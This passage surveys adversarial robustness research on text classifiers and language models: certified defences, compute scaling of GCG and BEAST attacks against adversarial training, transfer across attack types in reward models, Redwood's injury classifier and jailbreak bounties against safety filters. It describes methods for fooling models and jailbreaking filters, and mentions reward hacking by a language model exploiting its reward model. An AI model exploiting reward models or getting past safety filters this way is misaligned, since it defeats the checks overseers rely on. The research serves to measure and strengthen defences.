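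Limiting every layer also makes the classifier much less accurate. In a test on SST-2, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% clean accuracy and no certificates, while the limited models reached 63% to 67%. The method doesn't cover BERT, because one edit can change several subword tokens and there is no general limit on how fast such a model's output can change.

Smoothing can also handle insertions. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each token with probability $p$ and takes a vote over many such copies. If an attacker edits $r$ tokens, all the edited tokens disappear from a share $p^r$ of the copies, so the correct class can lose at most $1 - p^r$ of the vote. If $p = 0.9$ and the correct class starts with 95% of the vote, it keeps a majority after any five insertions, deletions or substitutions. The classifier gets only about a tenth of the text, which is less of a problem when the text is long. *AdaptDel*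 (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts. This raised the median number of altered texts that a certificate covers by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

### Changes outside the proof

A list-based certificate offers no protection against words that are not on the list. SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%, but its accuracy was less than half that in Li and colleagues' comparison, where TextFooler used words outside the list. *Text-CRS* reports 83.8% for SAFER, but on stored TextFooler texts that had fooled an undefended BERT, which is an easier test than a new attack on SAFER itself. Ye and colleagues suggested adding an "unknown" token to every word's list, but left this to future work.

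The certificates of Jia and colleagues and of SAFER don't cover insertions. *Text-CRS* certifies them by adding noise to the word vectors and shuffling their order. Its certified accuracy for BERT on IMDB is 84.0% to 90.8%. But according to Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, certificates based on word vectors typically don't cover a single real edit. Deletion-based certificates do cover real edits, but a paraphrase can change most of the words and their order, which is far more than five edits.

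A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. If a spammer has already altered a message so that the filter misclassifies it, it may still be possible to prove that a few further changes won't alter the wrong answer. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but calculating it requires the correct labels, which aren't available when a filter is in use.

The permitted changes may also include some that alter the correct label, as synonym lists often do. A certificate then proves that the model gives the same prediction for texts that should be labeled differently. This is unavoidable in short texts when the certificate covers arbitrary edits. For example, a classifier certified to call "a great film" positive after any one-word substitution must also call "a terrible film" positive. A single edit is less likely to change the meaning of a longer text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues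 suggest that this is why the SST-2 sentences they could certify averaged 127 characters, while the others averaged 98.

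## Attack and defence compute in language-model classifiers

A certificate holds however long an attacker searches, but a defence without one can still be useful if it makes the search take a lot of computation. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the computation needed to attack and defend classifiers, using models of which the largest was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. Adversarial training made the models much harder to fool, but the computation needed to attack them rose more slowly than the computation used for the training.

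### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the classifiers came from Pythia, a family of ten language models that share the same training data and procedure and differ mainly in size. Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that outputs class scores, leaving models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a newer family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

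The six tasks include spam detection and classifying IMDB film reviews. In two others, the model picks which of two conversations shows an AI assistant being more helpful, or more harmless. In the last two, which are artificial, it checks whether two passwords match or picks the longer of two words. Even the smallest Pythia model had 98.0% clean accuracy on spam and 86.1% on film reviews, but no model reached 75% on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks.

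All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of the text:

| Attack | Tokens added | What the attacker needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | 10 | The predicted label |
| BEAST | 25 | Scores |
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | 10 | Gradients and scores |

RandomToken tries random strings until one works. BEAST builds its string token by token, keeping the versions that bring the model closest to a wrong answer. GCG uses gradients to shortlist changes to the string, then tests them on the model.

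Appending tokens leaves the original wording intact, so the correct label usually stays the same, but a reader would notice the gibberish at the end. One attacked email ends with a string of unrelated words, including "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". This is closer to the attack Lowd and Meek studied, in which spammers padded messages with innocent words, than to TextFooler, which replaces words. Howe and colleagues checked the labels of a sample of attacked texts by hand, but some labels on the harmless task may still be doubtful. One BEAST string in that task appears to include the sentence "They say you're too moronic", which could be read as part of the second conversation.

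### Size alone is unreliable

On film reviews, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly 100% of texts and the largest on under 20%. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. The Qwen2.5 models differed less in robustness than the Pythia models did, and the larger ones were not more robust on spam. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), size also did not reliably predict the robustness of reward models, which score the quality of a text.

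The benefit of model size also depends on how strong the attack is. In an earlier version of the study, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues had to choose the number of GCG steps carefully for each task, because attack success approached 100% when GCG ran for longer. They used ten steps for three tasks and two for the others.

### What more computation buys the attacker

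The study counts computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. Pythia's pretraining used about 300 billion tokens, so a model with $N$ parameters took

$$6 \times N \times 3 \times 10^{11} = 1.8 \times 10^{12} N$$

Howe and colleagues measure the compute used by an attack in FLOPs and express it as a share of the model's pretraining compute. For Pythia, a given number of attack steps on a given text is the same share at every model size, because both quantities are proportional to the number of parameters, $N$. A larger model therefore doesn't look more robust just because it takes more compute to run.

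Attack success rose smoothly with computation. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation per text, the relationship was roughly

$$\log_{10} \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10} \kappa + b,$$

which means that the odds of success grow in proportion to $\kappa^a$. Suppose $a$ is 0.5. An attacker who spends 100 times as much multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a success rate of 1% to 9.2%. Spending another 100 times as much raises it to about 50%. A low success rate at one budget therefore says little about what a richer attacker could do.

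In many settings $a$ was smaller for larger models, so extra computation helped the attacker less against them. In GCG attacks on the password and word-length tasks, $a$ hardly depended on model size. In BEAST attacks on the spam classifiers, extra computation helped more against larger models.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG, with a procedure that approximates the min-max objective by attacking the current model in every round:

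1. Attack 200 training texts and add the results to a pool.
2. Train on 1,000 texts, drawn from the pool and the clean data. At most 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent texts and those with a high loss.
3. Increase the number of attack steps for the next round, from 8 at the start to 64 at the end.

To keep the total computation similar, they gave smaller models more rounds, up to 60, and the largest only 5.

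On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Before adversarial training, an attack on a Pythia spam classifier that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. More attack compute still raised the success rate smoothly, but from a lower starting point.

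Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated both effects from the study's published data, using Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. On spam, the computation needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), while the number of training examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times as large would need about four times the computation but only 38% as many examples.

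Pretraining a model that size takes ten times as much compute, so adversarial training's compute fell relative to pretraining's, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Canale's exponents for film reviews, passwords and word lengths were between 0.35 and 0.49.

These exponents may be too low because the smaller models trained for more rounds, against an attack that grew stronger more slowly. That may have made them appear to need more compute than they did. The four smallest models all had the same schedule, but four sizes are too few to test this, since the exponent for those models alone could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

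### The balance between attack and defence

Howe and colleagues plotted the computation spent on adversarial training against the computation an attacker needs per text for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means that the attacker's computation is proportional to the training computation raised to the power $s$. At a slope of 1, doubling the training computation doubles the computation the attacker needs.

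All the slopes were below 1. If a model's slope is 0.5 and the developer uses four times as much compute for training, the attacker needs only twice as much to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also uses four times as much has twice the compute needed, so the success rate rises, reaching 2.8% if $a = 0.5$ in the earlier formula.

The 2024 version of the study found rough parity between attack and defence compute in some settings. In an October 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, co-author Gleave (2024) described the two as rising in proportion. The later slopes are less favourable to the developer.

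Gleave also pointed out that the training takes orders of magnitude more compute than the attack. That comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because the developer trains once and the plot shows the compute for attacking a single text. At a 2% success rate, an attacker has to try about 50 texts for each success. A spammer who sends many different messages would have to run a new search for each one, unless the same string works on many of them.

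Howe and colleagues are more optimistic about larger models. They find that as models grow, defenders can use a smaller share of pretraining compute and still force attackers to use a larger share. If this trend continues, they argue, a large enough model will eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

That happens only if the benefit of size outweighs the effect of the slope. With a slope of 0.5, a developer who uses 100 times as much compute to train the same model raises the compute an attacker needs only 10 times. The attacker's compute therefore falls tenfold relative to the developer's, so more training alone moves the two sides further from parity. The spam plot stops at 6.7 billion parameters, and Canale found weak evidence that training compute rises faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones.

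The extrapolation also assumes that the attack stays the same. A search ten times as efficient as GCG would cut the attacker's compute tenfold at every model size. On the developer's side, Howe and colleagues suggest that training on perturbations inside the model might take less compute than generating attacks with GCG. The plot also leaves out the compute needed to run the larger model, which a spam filter would use on every email. Gleave adds that larger models are more valuable targets, so attackers may be willing to spend more on them.

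### Attacks the models had not trained against

The slopes were worse for the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues tested several such differences:

| Training attack | Test attack | Did the robustness carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end, up to 64 steps | GCG at the end, 128 steps | Yes, at every size |
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | Yes, at every size |
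| GCG at the end | GCG inserted 90% of the way through | Mostly in larger models |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | Not reliably at any size |
| RandomToken at the end | GCG at the end | Slightly, and more in smaller models |

BEAST was the weaker attack in this study, so resisting it after training against GCG is a fairly easy test. Moving the adversarial string is a more informative test because only the string's position changes. The models may have partly learned to give less weight to the last few tokens, which would not help when the string comes first. The result for strings at the start of the text is less certain than the others because the test needed so much compute that Howe and colleagues did only one training run per model.

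Results for the string inserted near the end also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model stayed robust on the spam task but not on the harmless task, which is harder.

Training against random strings gave little protection from GCG. The attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and it fell less on larger ones. In Canale's reanalysis of four tasks, GCG's success rate stayed above 10% throughout training for every model trained this way. Every test in the study used inserted tokens, so the results don't show whether the training helps against misspellings or synonyms.

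### Measuring robustness by the attacker's effort

A success rate after ten attempts treats a cheap attempt and an expensive one alike. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plotted success against the total FLOPs spent and reported the amount at which half of the attacks succeed. They tested generative models rather than classifiers, with prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. These are their figures for Qwen2.5, in trillions of FLOPs:

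| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Another language model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made prompt templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

The largest model took 20 times as much computation to attack with GCG as the smallest, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. The success rate of templates within ten attempts fell only from 99% to 94%. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least computation, so a test with GCG alone would greatly overstate the benefit of size.

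Much of the twentyfold increase probably comes from the extra computation needed to run a model 14 times as large. Howe and colleagues' method removes this effect by dividing by pretraining computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues' absolute totals also look too low. Their formula includes the computation used by a separate model that judges each reply, and by that formula a single judgement takes about 30 trillion FLOPs, more than the 8.2 trillion they report for an entire template attack on the smallest model.

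Attackers can also save compute by searching on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and submitted them to Qwen3 8B, where 15% succeeded. If this also works on adversarially trained classifiers, which they did not test, the compute needed to attack the large model directly would overstate its robustness.

Safety training increased the compute needed for some attacks and reduced it for others. GCG never reached a 50% success rate within ten steps against the ordinary Qwen3 4B, but it did against a version with extra safety training, using 189 trillion FLOPs. The compute needed for template attacks rose from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training prompts, which were in natural language and so unlike GCG's strings.

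Other measures count attempts instead of FLOPs. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes using a small test to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. This can distinguish between attacks that succeed equally often on the first attempt but improve at different rates with more attempts.

*TRACE* (2026) calculates the expected effort per success by dividing the average effort per target by the success rate. Its robustness index is the expected effort per success with a defence divided by the same figure without one. If an attacker averages 5 attempts per target and succeeds half the time, each success takes an average of 10 attempts. If a defence raises the average to 20 attempts per target and lowers the success rate to 10%, each success takes an average of 200 attempts, and the index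 is 20. The index applies only to the attack used to measure it, and the same defence could score much lower against an attack that takes less effort.

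## Whether training against one attack protects against others

An attacker can make any kind of change to a text, so a developer who trains against one kind needs to know how well that training protects against others. On datasets other than IMDB, training with A2T did little against TextFooler, although both attacks swap in synonyms. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares a broader range of attacks, including ones that misspell words, replace them or insert whole sentences. It tests them on models that give texts a score instead of a class.

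### Why a scoring model has the same weakness

Tamber and colleagues studied three kinds of scoring model. A dense retriever turns a search query and a passage into vectors and scores the passage by how similar the vectors are. A reranker processes the query and the passage together and reorders the retriever's best results. A reward model scores a language model's replies to a prompt.

Reward models train on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better. If the better reply scores $s_+$ and the worse one $s_-$, the model's probability for the right choice is

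$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_+ - s_-)}},$$

and training minimises $-\log p$. This is the formula for a two-class classifier, with the difference between the scores as the logit. An attacker who edits the worse reply until the difference falls below zero has flipped the answer. Retrievers and rerankers train with the same kind of loss, on one relevant passage and seven others.

The invented classifier's logit can serve as a score for how favourable a review is. "A great film" scores 1.8 and "a fine film" scores −0.4. Each extra copy of "film" adds 0.3, so an attacker who adds eight copies to the second review raises its score to 2.0. It then ranks above "a great film", although it is no more favourable.

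A successful attack on a scoring model is easy to define, because an irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one. But this assumes that the passage stays irrelevant while the attacker edits it. In one published example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the attack turned half of a passage about trees into sentences about coffee poisoning. The passage was therefore somewhat closer to the topic when it ranked first.

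### Five kinds of training

The retriever had 110 million parameters, the reranker 600 million and the main reward model 3 billion. Tamber and colleagues trained each one in five ways:

- **Letter and word edits:** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **Gradient-guided swaps:** replace tokens with ones that HotFlip's gradient method picks out.
- **Embedding perturbations:** take one step of projected gradient descent on the token embeddings.
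- **Inserted text:** add an unrelated sentence or, for the two search models, add the query itself to an irrelevant passage.
- **Paraphrase:** have a language model reword the text, and train the scoring model to give both versions similar scores.

For edits, swaps and inserted sentences, the training adds a penalty whenever the altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$. In its simplest form, the loss becomes

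$$L + w \, \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the training. Tamber and colleagues tried a weak, a medium and a strong setting of each method. They also combined the first four methods, leaving out paraphrase because it had helped so little.

They then attacked the models with letter and word edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted text. They also used one attack that none of the models had trained against, in which a masked language model suggests replacement words. The goal of the editing attacks was to move an irrelevant passage to the top of the results, or a rejected reply above the better one. At each step, the search made 16 variants of each of its 16 current versions and kept the highest-scoring of these 256 candidates. Over 512 steps, it could score about 131,000 versions of a single text, many times the average for TextFooler even on long articles.

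### Where the protection carried over

These are the attack success rates against reward models trained at medium strength. Each editing attack was tried on 300 rejected replies. An inserted sentence counted as a success if it raised the score of a good reply by any amount.

| Training | Letter and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
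| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Letter and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrase | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on gradient-guided swaps cut that attack's success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%, and also helped against letter and word edits. Against masked-model swaps, it protected only 7 of the 300 replies. Masked-model swaps don't require gradients, so more people can use them, and they took about half as many steps as gradient-guided swaps against the ordinary reward model. Testing only with gradient-guided swaps would therefore have missed the more damaging attack.

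Stronger training against one attack gave more protection against others. At the strongest setting, training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of letter and word edits to 30.3%, of gradient-guided swaps to 42.0% and of masked-model swaps to 89.7%, all lower than with combined training at medium strength. Combined training protected against a wider range of attacks, however. The model trained only on strong gradient-guided swaps gave a higher score after 1.04% of sentence insertions, compared with 0.03% for the combined model.

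Inserted text was a bigger problem for the search models. An unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score 21.1% of the time with the ordinary reranker, 23.0% after training on letter and word edits, and 21.8% after training on gradient-guided swaps. Training on inserted text reduced the rate to 0.2%. A likely reason is that edits and swaps produce odd-looking words, which a model can learn to discount, but this doesn't help against an inserted sentence made of normal words in a normal order.

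Protection didn't reliably carry over in the other direction either. Training on inserted text made the reward model harder to attack with edits but made the reranker slightly easier. It raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps against the reranker from 97.9% to 100%, and the swaps took fewer steps. For the retriever, even training on inserted text only reduced the success rate of inserted sentences from 31.2% to 10.2%.

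The combined method had little effect on ordinary performance. The average score on standard tests rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model.

### More edits, but the same success rate

Combined training raised the average number of gradient-guided swaps needed against the retriever from 16.2 to 24.2, but the attack still succeeded every time. The success rate is the share of texts for which an attack needs no more edits than the limit allows. Training can therefore raise the number of edits needed for every text without lowering the success rate, as long as those numbers stay within the limit.

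Suppose training halves what each "film" adds to the invented classifier's score, from 0.3 to 0.15. The scores of "a great film" and "a fine film" still differ by 2.2, so an attacker now needs 15 extra copies instead of eight. With a limit of 512 edits, the attack succeeds before and after training, but with a limit of ten, its success rate falls from 100% to 0%.

Tamber and colleagues saw the same effect when they changed the size of the search. They attacked the retriever with letter and word edits, before and after strong training on such edits:

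| Search | Ordinary training | Strong training on edits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates per step, up to 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 256 candidates per step, up to 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The bigger search shows that most of the successful edits still existed after training but took longer to find, which made the training seem to have almost solved the problem when tested with the smaller search. Attack success similarly kept rising with computation in Howe and colleagues' experiments.

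Tamber and colleagues counted every failed attack as 512 steps, so the averages partly reflect how often attacks failed. For gradient-guided swaps on the reward model, the average rose from 93.8 to 258 steps after training on such swaps. Without the failures, the average works out at about 73 steps before training and 140 after. For masked-model swaps, the average without failures rose from about 45 to 63.

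### Training a language model against the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to write replies that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad reply, the language model learns to produce it, a problem called reward hacking. The language model then acts like an attacker that can try again at every training step.

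Tamber and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with either an ordinary reward model or one that had gone through combined adversarial training. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared their replies on 1,774 prompts. Replies from the versions trained with the more robust reward models won about 46% of the comparisons and lost between 39% and 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is statistically significant but small. The versions trained with the more robust reward models also tended to drift less from the original Llama during training, as one would expect if they had found fewer ways to exploit the reward model.

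Better accuracy on ordinary replies probably doesn't explain the result. The most strongly trained reward model scored 67.1% on standard tests, against 66.9% for the ordinary one, and had a slightly higher loss on held-out data. The language model trained with it still won more comparisons than it lost. But the evidence that reward hacking decreased is indirect, and an automatic judge may share some of the reward model's weaknesses. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, GPT 5.1 gave the top relevance score to a passage with a violent command inserted at the start.

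### An injury classifier with human attackers

Unlike an automatic attack, which follows a fixed procedure, a person can invent new tricks. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier against human attackers. They wanted a filter that would not miss a single serious case.

The test task was to keep injuries out of computer-written fiction, and the worst error was to let one through. A language model added a fourth sentence to three from fan fiction. The classifier, a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, then checked whether the new sentence introduced an injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted as injuries.

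Ziegler and colleagues first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding each round's texts to the training data:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would miss.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those texts. The researchers kept the paraphrases that got past the classifier, had people label them and added 12,514 to the training data.
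3. Contractors rewrote texts with the help of a software tool, which gave 4,904 more.

The tool works like a synonym attack controlled by a person. It highlights the words with the largest gradients, and when the user clicks on one, it lists plausible replacements, ranked by how much they lower the classifier's score. The user decides which replacements keep the injury in the story. Other people then label the result, so fewer wrong labels should reach the training data than with an automatic attack.

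To make the comparison fair, Ziegler and colleagues removed one ordinary example for every adversarial one they added. They also used a form of virtual adversarial training for every classifier, including the baseline, so the experiment measures the effect of adding human attacks to that training.

### Twice as long to find a failure

Contractors then attacked the baseline and the final classifier. The table shows how many minutes they took on average to find a text that fooled each one, with 95% confidence intervals.

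| Attackers | Baseline | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

The training roughly doubled the time needed to fool the classifier, both with and without the tool. According to the conference version's abstract, the time without the tool tripled, but the measured times give a factor of 2.2. Some of the protection carried over from one round to the next. Classifiers trained only on handwritten examples, or on those and the paraphrases, already took longer to fool with the tool than the baseline.

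On ordinary story text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 described an injury, and the baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these. They missed so few mostly because they used a very cautious threshold, blocking any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. Both also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences. A spam filter with the same false positive rate would block about a quarter of legitimate mail, but the rate was acceptable here because the language model could write another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones.

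The test was also too small to detect an improvement, because each classifier had only two or three misses. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 3 in 100,000 of the sentences that passed the baseline filter described an injury, compared with about 2 in 100,000 for the final filter, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

### What the classifier still missed

The texts that contractors used to fool the classifier became milder as training went on. One that fooled the baseline implied that a character had lost a hand. The worst of ten sampled texts that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died some time before. But the researchers found much worse failures when they used the tool themselves, so the milder texts don't show that the classifier had learned to catch the serious cases. In about 40 minutes, one researcher wrote a sentence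 in which a man's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by a rambling clause about patrol vehicles and watercraft. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%.

In September 2022, Redwood Research acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the work had fallen well short of its aim and that the original announcement had been too positive. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs in the contractors' texts. Contractors tended to repeat tricks that worked, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting texts with the tool. A classifier could learn to flag those tricks without getting any better at recognising injuries. The doubled times don't rule this out, because many of the contractors' habits could appear in both the training texts and the test.

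Redwood Research did not consider the project proof that adversarial training fails, because its design choices could explain the weak result. The team thought more frequent retraining would have forced the contractors to find new tricks, which fits Ivgi and Berant's results with online training. They also wanted to pay contractors for the most blatant failures instead of borderline ones. The classifier may have been too small as well, since it failed to fit the adversarial examples it had.

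### Filters on language models

Developers have since used classifiers as filters to stop language models from helping with weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained such filters for the AI company Anthropic on synthetic examples, including attacks generated by a language model. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts on a prototype, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unfiltered model gives.

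That prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automatic test, compared with 14% without the filter. Sharma and colleagues had kept these attempts out of the training data, and some used new methods, so the result is evidence that protection can carry over. But the attempts were a fixed set, which is an easier test than a new search for attacks, as it was for A2T.

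A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of people's continued attacks on filters of this kind. An attack was high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Filter | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per thousand attempts | Hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 |
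| Checks each reply together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 |

The hours are not fully comparable, because those for the first two filters are averages for attacks that worked on all eight questions, while those for the other two cover any high-risk attack. Four of the 13 attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, so filters of this type can have universal jailbreaks even though the earlier search found none.

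The production version refused 0.05% of real requests and withstood about 1,736 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak. It has the lowest rate in the table, but a single success is weak evidence. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older design's rate. The participants also weren't the strongest attackers. None found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

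### The attacker's cost as a measure of safety

Most of these filters eventually failed, so the hours needed to break them are a better way to compare them than whether anyone has succeeded. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. For questions about biological weapons, however, its experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

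For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while the estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A defense that makes attacks take more work protects better when the attacker has to repeat that work, as a spammer may for each new message. An expert may need to spend several hours on a universal jailbreak only once, because it works on many questions and other people can copy it.

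How long an attack takes also depends on the attacker and their tools. Without Redwood's tool, fooling the baseline injury classifier took 20 minutes and fooling the final one took 44. With the tool, fooling the final classifier took 26 minutes, which undid most of the gain from training.
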